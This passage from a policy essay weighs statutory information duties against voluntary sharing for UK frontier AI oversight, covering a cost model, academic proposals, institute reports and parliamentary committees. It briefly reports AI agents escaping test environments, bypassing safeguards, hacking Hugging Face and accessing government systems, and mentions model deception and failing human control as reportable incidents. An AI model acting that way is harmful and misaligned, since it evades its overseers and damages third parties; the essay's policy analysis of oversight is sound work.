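An invented example shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that the risk from frontier AI is high. A strict substantive rule would cost 20 and would avert a loss of 100 if the risk is high. Delaying the rule by a year would cause a loss of 10 if the risk is high and no loss if it is low.

A government that passes the rule now loses 20 whatever the truth turns out to be, which is less than the 30 it would lose on average (0.3 × 100) if it never passed the rule. A government with no prospect of learning anything should therefore legislate at once.

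Now suppose it waits a year, with a probability *q* of learning the truth in that time. If it learns that the risk is low, it drops the rule and pays nothing. If it learns that the risk is high, it pays 20 for the rule and 10 for the delay. A government that learns the truth therefore pays 0.3 × 30 = 9 on average. One that learns nothing passes the rule anyway, a year late, and pays 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 23. The expected cost of waiting is

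9*q* + 23(1 − *q*) = 23 − 14*q*.

Knowing the truth is worth 14, because in the 70 percent of cases where the risk is low, it avoids a rule that costs 20.

An information duty costs *c* and gives the government a probability *p* of learning the truth within the same year. By the same reasoning, its total expected cost is 23 + *c* − 14*p*. The table assumes that *c* is 2 and *p* is 0.9.

| Policy | Expected cost | If *q* = 0.5 | If *q* = 0.85 |
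|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait, with voluntary sharing | 23 − 14*q* | 16 | 11.1 |
| Wait, with an information duty | 23 + *c* − 14*p* | 12.4 | 12.4 |

If voluntary sharing gives the government a 50 percent chance of learning the truth, waiting is better than the strict rule, as Sunak argued, and waiting with an information duty is better still. If voluntary sharing already gives it an 85 percent chance, the duty is no longer worth its cost. The duty is worth its cost, *c*, only if 14(*p* − *q*) is greater than *c*, where *p* and *q* are the chances of learning the truth with and without the duty. With these numbers, the duty has to raise that chance by more than about 14 percentage points.

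Two people can agree about the danger of AI and the cost of regulation but still disagree about the duty, because they differ on how much extra information compulsion would reveal. That may vary by subject. AISI can test whether a released model helps with hacking, so *q* is fairly high for that question. It is probably much lower for an internal incident that nobody outside the company has heard about.

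The harm from delay does not affect the choice between the duty and voluntary sharing, because the strict rule comes a year late in both cases, but it does affect whether to wait at all. If voluntary sharing has an even chance of revealing the truth, waiting is worse than adopting the strict rule now when the harm from a year's delay at high risk exceeds about 23. With the duty, that threshold rises to about 35.

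The example favors waiting in one respect, because it assumes that a government that learns nothing will pass the rule after a year. A real government might treat its continued ignorance as a reason to keep waiting. If it passed the rule only after learning that the risk was high, waiting would cost 30 − 21*q*, or 19.5 with an even chance of learning the truth. The duty would cost 13.1, so its advantage would grow from 3.6 to 6.4.

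The example also assumes that the government either learns the truth or knows that it hasn't. Selective sharing could leave it falsely reassured. If this happens one time in ten when the risk is high, the government loses 100 in those cases instead of paying 30. That adds 2.1 to the expected cost of waiting (0.3 × 0.1 × 70), slightly more than the cost of the duty.

However, *p* may be lower than supporters of compulsion expect. If companies become less candid once the law applies to them, *p* could even be lower than *q*.

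### Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell

The fifth premise is that information duties need less prior understanding than substantive rules. Casper and colleagues support it with an argument about what they call process regulation, which limits how developers work and includes information duties. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they think "the exact opposite applies" to process regulation, because governments can use it to get the understanding they lack.

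They set out 15 goals for governments that want more evidence and scored six countries and the European Union on them as of February 2025. The table gives the scores for the UK and the EU.

| Goal | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A public institute to study risks and evaluate systems | Met | Met |
| 2. Registration of frontier models | Not met | Met |
| 3. Documents on a model's intended uses and basic features | Not met | Met |
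| 4. Internal risk assessments | Not met | Met |
| 5. Risk assessments by independent third parties | Not met | Partly met |
| 6. Plans to reduce risks to society | Not met | Met |
| 7. Reports on use and effects after release | Not met | Met |
| 8. Documents on security measures | Not met | Met |
| 9. Documents on computing power | Not met | Partly met |
| 10. Documents on how to shut a system down | Not met | Partly met |
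| 11. Access to these documents, in full for authorities and redacted for the public | Not met | Partly met |
| 12. Power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its peers' | Not met | Not met |
| 13. Labels on AI-generated content | Not met | Partly met |
| 14. Protection for whistleblowers | Not met | Met |
| 15. Incident reports | Not met | Met |

The UK and Canada each met only the first goal, which is the only one a government can meet without new duties or rules. Casper and colleagues noted that the British approach was still non-statutory and that draft legislation might appear within a few months.

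The score exaggerates the number of separate gaps. A country that does not require the documents in goals 2 to 10 has nothing to make available under goal 11 and nothing for a court to compare under goal 12. The whistleblowing goal concerns people who report breaches of these AI regulations, so a country without such regulations will normally fail it too. The table also counts only what the law requires, not what developers do voluntarily. It is good evidence that Britain relied almost entirely on cooperation, but it does not measure how well that cooperation worked.

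Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that the goals would burden developers. They argue that producing documents costs much less than complying with substantive restrictions, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments and staged release.

That reply also supports the other side. If the largest developers already do these things and share the results, a duty adds little to their burden but also reveals little new. In the worked example, this makes *c* smaller and *q* larger. The duty would matter most for companies that had made no such promise or later wanted to abandon one.

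The second objection is that the documents could lead to further regulation and lawsuits. Casper and colleagues concede that this happens and can hurt companies. But they argue that people would still have to examine the evidence and decide that any later rule was justified, and that a democratic society should not be protected from information about what it consumes. This argument is persuasive if officials read the evidence well, but an alarming test result with no context could lead to a bad law. A developer that fears this has one more reason to avoid creating the record.

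### Bommasani and his co-authors

Part of their paper is directed at *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), which came out five days before Newsom's veto. In it, seventeen researchers argued that evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". They feared that passing significant legislation without clearly understanding the risks could do more harm than good.

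This sounds like Sunak's position, but in the same article Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency requirements for advanced models would make their risks easier to analyse. They also suggested a registry of capable models and a system for reporting harmful events. They wanted researchers and officials to agree in advance on a "blueprint" that matched possible developments, such as a model gaining a certain ability, to suitable policy responses. People who disagreed about how likely a development was could still agree on what to do if it happened.

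Casper and colleagues found the plan's four milestones easy to agree with but "unworkably vague". One milestone, a taxonomy of risks, already existed in the AI Risk Repository, a database published earlier that year. They worried that opponents of regulation could use such calls for research to delay action. They complained that five of the seventeen co-authors had links to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. They say the article later gained a general note that several authors had other affiliations, without naming them. The undisclosed links are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not show that its argument is wrong.

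The two groups' positions then grew closer. Five of the seventeen worked on the California report of June 2025, and Bommasani was one of its two lead writers. In it, Bommasani and colleagues recommended "evidence-generating policy" and cited the paper by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell alongside one of Bommasani's own. They discussed measures such as publishing information about safety practices, protecting outside researchers and whistleblowers, and reporting harmful events, but took no position on any particular bill.

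They argued that most of this would have few drawbacks because companies already produce much of the information for their own use, and the industry's practices are still so undeveloped that it can become more open without giving up much privacy, security or innovation. They also warned of "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change.

Some disagreement remains over which companies to cover. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on cost or computing power for process regulation, since at worst some companies fill in forms unnecessarily. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues wrote that there was "no solid evidence" behind the numbers in existing thresholds. The California report accepts computing power as an easy first filter but advises against relying on it alone.

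This convergence makes it harder to cite "evidence-based policy" as a reason to reject information duties. It is weaker evidence that the duties work, because both groups relied mainly on argument and examples from other industries.

### Knowing what to ask

Sunak's question can also apply to the information duties, because ministers who don't understand frontier AI may not know what to ask about it.

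The 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues lends this objection some support. It lists as unsettled which models a law should cover, what developers should report, who should receive which information, and how much disclosure would be useful before the burden became too great. A badly chosen question wastes a company's time and may give officials false confidence. For example, a government that asked only about the computing power used in training would have missed that, by 2025, developers were also improving their models by using more computing power when the models answered questions.

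The critics reply that a government can start with broad questions and refine them. Officials need little expertise to ask a developer which models it is training, which safety tests it has run, what the results were and what has gone wrong. If the list of tests includes one they had not thought of, they can ask for the full results, and later for access to repeat the test themselves. They learn most of what they need to know at each step from the answers to the previous one.

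A statute can allow for this by setting the purpose and limits of a regulator's power to ask questions, and letting the regulator choose the questions. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to deciding which models pose a systemic risk. Its default threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic calculations a computer does) during training, but the regulator can consider other criteria, such as the number of registered business users. A scientific panel can also raise an alert about a model below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that every such law include a way to change both the threshold's value and what it measures.

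This answers the objection better for disclosure duties than for testing duties, which still require someone to choose the test.

A substantive rule can require no more knowledge than an information duty. *Technology Speed Limits* proposes a cap on how fast a technology may grow, which the regulator adjusts over time, and argues that this gives the best worst-case guarantee however people learn about the technology. A regulator could impose the cap while knowing little about the dangers. But the cap would restrict useful as well as dangerous technology, and the regulator would need reliable figures on how fast developers were expanding, which might require a disclosure duty.

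Broad powers also have drawbacks. A company can't budget for questions that nobody has written yet, and officials may collect far more information than they read. Parliament could limit this by covering only the largest developers and requiring the regulator to explain why it needs the information, though if that requirement were strict, the regulator would again have to know something before it could ask.

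The government also needs experts who can tell a full answer from an evasive one. That need is the best argument for building AISI early, but it does less to justify leaving AISI without powers. Even if ministers had put a bill in the King's Speech of November 2023, Parliament would have needed months to pass it, and AISI's staff could have spent that time working out what to ask first.

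## Who put the argument to the UK government

In July 2023, three months before Sunak's speech, the Ada Lovelace Institute told the government that it relied too heavily on industry for its knowledge of AI and should eventually require developers to tell it more. The institute is an independent research body funded by the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust. Over the next three years, four parliamentary committees took up parts of the argument.

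The proposals differed. The early ones were mostly for developers to share information, voluntarily at first and perhaps by law later. By late 2026 the institute and two of the committees wanted a regulator that could also stop or withdraw a model. That is a substantive power, and the government's need to learn is not enough on its own to justify it.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute in July 2023

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) responded to the March white paper and to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the institute welcomed. Four of its 18 recommendations (13 to 16) deal with foundation models and how the government could learn more about them.

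The institute worried that a government relying on industry's expertise might write rules that suited the established companies. In Recommendation 15, it therefore asked for pilot projects, probably run by the Taskforce, to build knowledge inside government. These could include a national collection of AI harms and failures, tests for problems such as a model explaining how to make a bomb, and regular monitoring of computing power. The monitoring could start before any new law, using financial reports, customs data and whatever information developers volunteered.

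To support its case for collecting reports of failures, the institute cited a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of those who responded, 96 percent agreed that developers should report safety incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) to the state.

Recommendation 16 proposed requiring developers to tell the government when they began a large training run, which would warn officials that a more capable model was coming. Developers would also have to provide the results of their own audits, information about their suppliers and access to their training data. This fully qualified as information-forcing regulation. The institute's main reason for it was that the government and regulators would gain "greater visibility and understanding" of AI.

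However, the institute suggested that developers first report voluntarily or under contract, building on the access that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had just promised. Parliament could make reporting compulsory later. A contract, unlike a promise, could be enforced in court. The institute also pointed to a GovAI proposal by Mulani and Whittlestone for a voluntary pilot scheme.

The other two recommendations were meant to prepare for legislation. Recommendation 14 was that the government review how well regulators could enforce existing law against foundation models, given how little information they could get about the models. The review would help identify which reporting duties were needed. Recommendation 13 was that ministers set aside parliamentary time immediately, because that time is scarce and some of the measures would need an act of Parliament.

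At this stage, the institute and the government both wanted the state to build up its own expertise and were willing to start with voluntary access. But only the institute treated this access as temporary, and it asked the government to plan for a replacement.

It also proposed that the reporting duties cover all powerful foundation models available in Britain, not only "frontier" ones. That avoids having to define "frontier" in law but subjects more companies to the duties, which strengthens the objection that regulation hinders innovation.

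### Mittelstadt's different reply

Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, criticised Sunak's speech on the day he gave it. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Mittelstadt called the claim that we do not understand AI "overly bleak". He thought Sunak had ignored researchers who had spent years explaining how AI works and mapping its most serious social and ethical risks.

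Mittelstadt also argued that legislators do not need to understand a technology fully before they regulate it. The European Data Protection Directive of 1995 included rules on automated data processing long before today's AI existed. Laws against discrimination likewise set out what society expects, regardless of what a technology can do. He feared that if governments waited for AI's effects to become clear, companies would decide what was possible and appropriate to regulate.

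Mittelstadt's argument differs from the information-forcing one because he denied that the state knew too little to legislate. The information-forcing critics accept that it did, but say the law can help it learn. If Mittelstadt was right, Parliament could have passed substantive rules in 2023.

His argument is persuasive for discrimination, since Parliament does not need to know how recruitment software works to forbid employers from rejecting applicants because of their race. It is less persuasive for the dangers that Sunak described first, such as chemical and biological weapons. A rule against releasing models that give serious help to a weapon-maker requires a way to measure serious help, and in 2023 the science of such tests was at an early stage. Mittelstadt was mainly interested in social harms that people could already observe and considered many of the longer-term risks far-fetched,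 so he and Sunak were partly discussing different risks.

Even a rule that is easy to write may be hard to enforce without information. An investigator who suspects that recruitment software discriminates has to find out how it treats applicants, and the company has the records.

Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor responding to the same speech, came closer to the information-forcing argument. Companies were running driverless taxis in San Francisco, and the cars occasionally behaved dangerously. He wanted independent researchers to study the data, and said that regulation might be needed if the companies would not share it.

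Matthias Holweg, of Oxford's business school, doubted that British rules would matter much. He expected companies to follow one global standard, and thought the EU's AI Act would set it. That would reduce the influence of a British information duty, but companies would also spend less on complying if it required documents they were already preparing for the EU.

### Two committees in 2024

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) reported in February 2024 on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. It considered the testing of high-risk, high-impact models and whether existing regulators could do their job. According to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a summary by the technology industry's trade association, the peers wanted some regulators to have powers to investigate and penalise companies. They also made it an immediate priority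 to develop accredited standards and common auditing methods.

A power to investigate lets a regulator obtain information, and common auditing methods make it comparable between companies. But the peers wanted Britain to regulate proportionately and choose its own course, and were not asking for a general law on AI. Another of their recommendations, listed by the law firm Burges Salmon, would force disclosure so that copyright owners could check whether a developer had used their work without permission.

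The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), divided the subject into twelve challenges, including liability, international coordination and the possible threat to human existence. When the committee published its final report on 28 May 2024, AISI had existed for nearly seven months, and there was some evidence of whether developers were keeping their promises.

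Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*, an article for a security magazine, that the MPs had found AISI unable to get access to some developers' models for pre-deployment testing, which was supposed to be a focus of its work. This was direct evidence against the premise that developers would voluntarily give AISI the access it needed.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access to its models, contrary to the agreement at Bletchley Park, and to report the company's reasons. The reasons matter because a developer with serious security concerns would be in a different position from one that simply did not want outsiders to test its model.

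Naming companies puts mild pressure on them without needing a statute. This may be enough for a company that wants to look responsible, but it cannot force an unwilling one to hand over a model. The committee also thought regulators needed more money, and called the £10 million announced for them "clearly insufficient" compared with even the British revenues of the leading AI developers.

### From access to a regulator

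On 13 July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a second report, in which it asked for much more than it had in its first. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for releasing them and intervene when it found harm. The institute had also argued for stronger powers over testing in its earlier paper "Safety first?".

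The institute praised AISI's technical ability as world-class, but complained that AISI still depended on companies' cooperation and that its findings did not lead to regulatory action. Compulsory access would solve only the first problem, because a government may know exactly what is wrong with a model and still have no legal power to act.

Oliver Ritchie, a co-author of the history of British AI regulation quoted earlier, made a similar case before Andy Burnham became prime minister. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, he called on Burnham to keep Labour's 2024 manifesto promise of binding regulation and to make pre-deployment testing mandatory. He pointed out that most frontier developers had already agreed to such testing in voluntary principles drawn up at Seoul, so the law would largely enforce existing commitments.

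He took seriously the worry that compulsion would make developers less candid with AISI. He proposed keeping AISI and the regulator separate, with strict limits on what they could share. He said financial regulation had solved a similar problem decades ago, and that companies already trusted AISI not to pass confidential information to bodies such as the competition authority.

The separation would protect candour, but if AISI learned something alarming in confidence, the regulator might not hear of it. The regulator would therefore need its own powers to obtain information, and some developers might have to answer similar questions twice.

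Ritchie was equally worried about relying on voluntary access. AISI gives companies a useful free service, but he thought they might become less willing to share their models as those models grew more dangerous. Once AISI has told a company about a risk, the company can no longer plausibly claim ignorance, which could make it easier to sue for negligence. If he is right, the good record of voluntary access so far is a poor guide to how well it will work when AISI finds serious risks. This is a prediction about incentives, and Ritchie gave no example of a company that had withdrawn for this reason.

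### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

In September 2026 two committee chairs questioned the voluntary approach within ten days of each other. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. In July several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She did not propose a law.

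*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026 by Alex Sobel's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee of MPs and peers received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions for its inquiry. It was concerned about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain a remedy. Its examples included software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and systems that recognise faces in public without consent.

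The committee noted that regulators could not test a system before release or prevent its release if the risk was unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. It wanted the new body to test systems before they reached the market and withdraw risky ones, according to *AI & Human Rights* by Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), three members of the law firm Brabners.

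Learning about AI was only part of the purpose. The committee also wanted to ban the most dangerous uses and to make developers responsible for harm they were best placed to prevent. It wanted people to be told when a system that could significantly affect them was in use, a disclosure duty designed to help them protect their rights rather than to help the government write better laws.

Sobel directly attacked the idea of learning first. According to *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, a report by Turkey's state broadcaster TRT Haber, he said that in a fast-moving field, waiting to see what happens does not build the capacity to deal with AI and means noticing the growing risks too late. This criticism fits a government that only waits better than one that has built AISI in the meantime, although AISI's tests cover few of the harms that most concerned his committee.

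However, several regulators told the committee that their greatest difficulty was a lack of resources rather than of statutory powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. If that is right, a new law without new money would achieve little. But these regulators oversee particular uses of AI, and no British regulator has the job of testing frontier models. Their answer is therefore weaker evidence about whether AISI needs a legal right to see those models.

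Ludlam and her co-authors raised two further objections. One regulator for the whole economy might lack specialist knowledge of hospitals or law firms, for example. AI products also keep changing after release, so a single pre-release test soon goes out of date. The first objection is weaker against a body that tests only frontier models, since that is already a specialism. The second applies to any pre-deployment test, voluntary or compulsory.

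### The hearing of 13 October 2026

Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated on frontier developers, inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed some possible questions. One was whether companies should decide for themselves if a model was powerful enough to need independent testing. Another was whether they accepted mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour by a model and signs that human control was failing.

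The companies disagreed. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said the rules should be mandatory. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI was more cautious but also wanted some legal requirements, starting with incident reporting, and did not think voluntary commitments were a good long-term plan. When asked directly whether he supported a mandatory legal framework, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind replied that the company's priority was to work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed Britain's existing sector-specific regulators.

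Two developers asked for a law that would bind them, which is significant because the burden on developers is one of the main objections to such a law. They may also have had commercial reasons, since a company that already tests its models and reports incidents loses little from a rule that makes its rivals do the same.

Byrne told *Wired* that the session was meant to expose the companies' differences and to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. He was not a neutral questioner, which is a reason to read his conclusions critically, but it doesn't change what the witnesses said.

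### Three gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

Five weeks later, on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The committee wanted ministers to close them through an AI safety and security bill in the next parliamentary session. Three of the gaps are mainly about information: Britain has no statutory power to obtain model access, no independent verification of safety claims, and no mandatory incident reporting.

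The committee said that voluntary cooperation had made AISI's work possible but did not guarantee it access to new models before release. At the hearing, Cat Little, the most senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office, had confirmed that the whole system was voluntary for the moment, Infobae reported. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, also acknowledged that AISI could not stop companies from releasing models it thought dangerous.

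British testers' access to new models had proved uncertain that autumn. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from them until the United States had reviewed the models. AISI wrote the same month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. In October Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

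This supports the committee's claim that voluntary access is not guaranteed, but it is weaker evidence that a British statute would solve the problem. An American company would find it hard to obey a British order to provide a model that its own government had asked it to withhold. The committee noted that firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would not cover a model the developer had no plans to sell there.

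Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers and Law, companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. Two companies could both truthfully call a model safe and mean different things. Independent evaluators were not guaranteed the access they needed to check.

The committee therefore wanted developers of designated high-risk systems to provide evidence for their safety claims and to give independent evaluators meaningful access. A significant change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment. This partly answers the Brabners lawyers' point that tests go out of date, but someone would still have to decide which changes were significant.

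The committee also hoped verification would benefit the economy. It thought Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the business of checking that AI systems are safe. Compulsory verification would give that industry customers at home. Some of the people selling assurance would therefore profit from the law, though this doesn't count against the safety argument.

The committee wanted a duty to report incidents and near misses. It cited recent cases in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, bypassed safeguards and accessed government systems, and said voluntary cooperation did not guarantee disclosure of such events. It also heard that existing reporting arrangements were fragmented. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, had separately argued for incident reporting.

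The former employees' evidence helps explain why news of an incident might not leave a company. SCL reports that they described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that can discourage staff from raising concerns. They had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), so they were not a representative sample of staff. Those who stayed might be happier with the company, but they would also have more to lose by criticising it publicly.

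Incident reporting had the widest support. OpenAI wanted it to be compulsory. The international guardrails that Burnham proposed that November included openness about incidents, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

### Law to learn and law to control

The table lists the main proposals in order of date.

| Date | Who | Power sought | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Ada Lovelace Institute | Reporting duties, voluntary at first and binding later | Government relied on industry for its knowledge of AI |
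| October 2023 | Brent Mittelstadt, University of Oxford | Rules on how companies design and use AI | Enough was already known to act |
| February 2024 | House of Lords committee | Powers for some regulators to investigate and penalise, and common audits | Sound oversight and responsible innovation |
| May 2024 | Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | Public naming of developers that refused access | AISI could not test some models before release |
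| July 2026 | Ada Lovelace Institute, in MLex | A regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release | AISI relied on cooperation, and its findings did not lead to action |
| September 2026 | Joint Committee on Human Rights | A regulator that can test systems and withdraw them | Existing law left people without protection or redress |
| November 2026 | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Access, verification and reporting duties, and a regulator that can stop a release | Voluntary cooperation guaranteed neither information nor action |

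The reporting duties that the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed in 2023 are the clearest example of legislation meant to gather information. The 2026 committees wanted information mainly so that a regulator could act on it. Under the business committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause dangerous training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service with uncontrollable risks.

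Independent verification can belong to either kind of law, depending on whether the developer needs a good result before it may release the model.

Sunak's argument that Britain should understand AI before legislating still has some force against powers to control it. The first gap on the committee's list is that Britain has not defined unacceptable harms or set thresholds for risk. Until ministers do, a regulator with the power to stop a release would have to decide case by case, and developers could not know in advance what would be allowed. Ministers would not need such a definition to require a developer to report that an agent has escaped from a test.

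By 2026 the critics' case also relied less on the government's ignorance. Both the institute and the business committee praised what AISI had become. It had developed through voluntary access, which is evidence for the government's original plan. The critics replied that developers could withdraw this access at any time, and that a government that discovered a danger through AISI would still have to ask the company to address it.

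## Duties to disclose test results and training information

In March 2023, seven months before Sunak's speech, his government raised the possibility of legally requiring developers to report to it. In a white paper, it called action on foundation models premature, but then suggested monitoring large language models through the computing power, or compute, used to train them, because compute is much easier to assess than data or talent. It said this could involve "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size".

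The white paper asked whether measuring compute was a potential tool for governing foundation models, and said elsewhere that the government was not then proposing new legal requirements. It did not say how large a model would have to be to trigger reporting, who would read the reports, or whether developers would have to report anything besides compute. It also warned that compute might become a worse guide to who had powerful models if AI development became more open. Still, ministers had considered an information duty while they thought it too early for substantive rules.

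Requiring disclosure is the least demanding of the powers critics wanted, because developers already have the information. Legislators still have to decide what the duty covers, who receives the information and when.

### Mulani and Whittlestone's training-run reports

In June 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone answered those questions in detail in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. They had interviewed policy researchers, British officials and staff at leading developers. That same week, three developers had promised the government early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone doubted that access alone would give officials enough warning. Public information was also becoming scarcer. OpenAI had declined to say how much compute it used for GPT-4 or how it had designed the model, citing competition and safety.

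One proposal was for developers to send the government a "training run report" on each new model above some level of compute or general ability. The section on capabilities would describe the model's intended uses and its scores on standard tests. It would also fully describe every evaluation the developer had run and the results, including tests for dangerous abilities such as designing weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

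The part on compute would state how many operations the training took, how long it lasted, and the number, type and location of the chips the developer used. Officials could use this information to forecast what later models might be able to do and how quickly policy would have to change.

Developers would send increasingly complete versions of the report before training, at intervals during it, and before and after release. Mulani and Whittlestone thought the government should ideally have it at least a month before training began and again at least a month before release. The version sent before training can't contain test results, but officials can learn from it that an unusually large model is planned.

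The reports would go to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, the government unit then responsible for AI policy. Mulani and Whittlestone thought a policy manager and two technical experts could handle them. Only a few trusted staff would see the unredacted versions, and they would advise regulators, standards bodies and security officials.

The scheme also included early access to finished models, but Mulani and Whittlestone gave three reasons why this could not replace the reports. A report would contain results from some tests that the government could not yet run itself, as well as facts that nobody can learn just by using a model. It would also arrive sooner than the access would. AISI's growth has since weakened the first reason, but not the other two.

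The scheme was voluntary. In a footnote, Mulani and Whittlestone warned that compulsory or duplicated requests "may reduce the amount and quality of information shared". They also worried that reporting might discourage developers from running evaluations that could reveal risks. They suggested assurances about how the government would use the reports, and possibly some protection from liability.

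The warning about compulsion had no evidence behind it, but it is plausible. A statute can require a table of scores, but it is hard to write one that makes researchers share their doubts about what the scores mean. However, a law could set a minimum for disclosure and leave developers free to tell AISI more.

### Who should see what

Rival developers and outside scientists could also use some of this information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts it into three categories by who should receive it. Two of the paper's ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Kolt did his work on it there, so the proposal partly reflects what people inside a developer thought acceptable.

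Only governments would receive information about development and deployment, such as a model's architecture, training data, compute and upcoming training runs. Governments, independent experts and other developers in the scheme would all receive information about risks and harms, including safety test results, and about measures to reduce them. A competitor could therefore learn that a model had helped testers break into a computer network without learning how the developer had trained it. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. For example, a technique for making a model behave safely may also help make it a good product.

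Kolt and colleagues suggested that developers receive their rivals' safety information only if they contribute their own, which would give them a reason to join a voluntary scheme. They also suggested removing developers' names from some reports before sharing them outside government. Developers could pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith.

They also described a compulsory version, which would punish negligent or deliberate misreporting, use approved auditors to detect it, and protect companies from legal liability arising from what they reported. Under either version, the body receiving the reports would need to keep them secure, understand them, be independent, and have the resources to respond. It would also need the legal authority to respond, which AISI lacks.

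*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national register that developers would have to join before releasing a frontier model. They would supply details including the model's size, compute, training data and evaluation results, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The register would impose only a duty to provide information, with no licensing requirements or compulsory safety standards.

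McKernon and colleagues propose fining developers a percentage of turnover for not registering, and requiring businesses that use a frontier model to check that it is on the register. An unregistered model would then lose customers, much as REACH keeps chemicals without data off the European market. Losing customers could affect a foreign developer that a national regulator would struggle to fine.

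### What developers disclose without a duty

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how it built its main model, what the model can do and what happens after release. The 2024 edition found uneven disclosure and an average score of 58. In the December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues found that the average had dropped to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models.

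The researchers changed some of the indicators and scored several companies for the first time, so the fall is an unreliable measure of declining openness. The range of scores is more informative. IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although IBM does not compete at the frontier, where secrets are worth more.

The difference between what a company publishes and what it tells a government in private also mattered in a British dispute about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the Seoul summit in 2024. They complained that the company had waited more than a month after people could use the model to publish details of its safety tests. Google replied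 that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by AISI and other outside testers.

The facts give both sides some support. Google published the information late rather than refusing to publish it, and the Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing test results. But a report that arrives a month late can't help anyone decide whether to use the model during that month. The episode is better evidence that voluntary promises are vague than that Google had something to hide. It also provides little evidence about whether AISI knew enough, which matters more to the argument about government ignorance than what the public knew.

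### The American reporting order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government. According to Kolt and colleagues, developers had to describe their training activities, say who owned and held the model weights, and hand over the results of red-team testing, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The order initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on genetic sequences.

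President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not say exactly what companies' reports had to contain. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The companies' reports were confidential, so there is little public evidence of what officials learned from them.

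A new president was able to abolish this legal duty as quickly as a developer can abandon a promise. A British act of Parliament would be harder to undo, although detailed rules that ministers make under it may not be.

### California and New York

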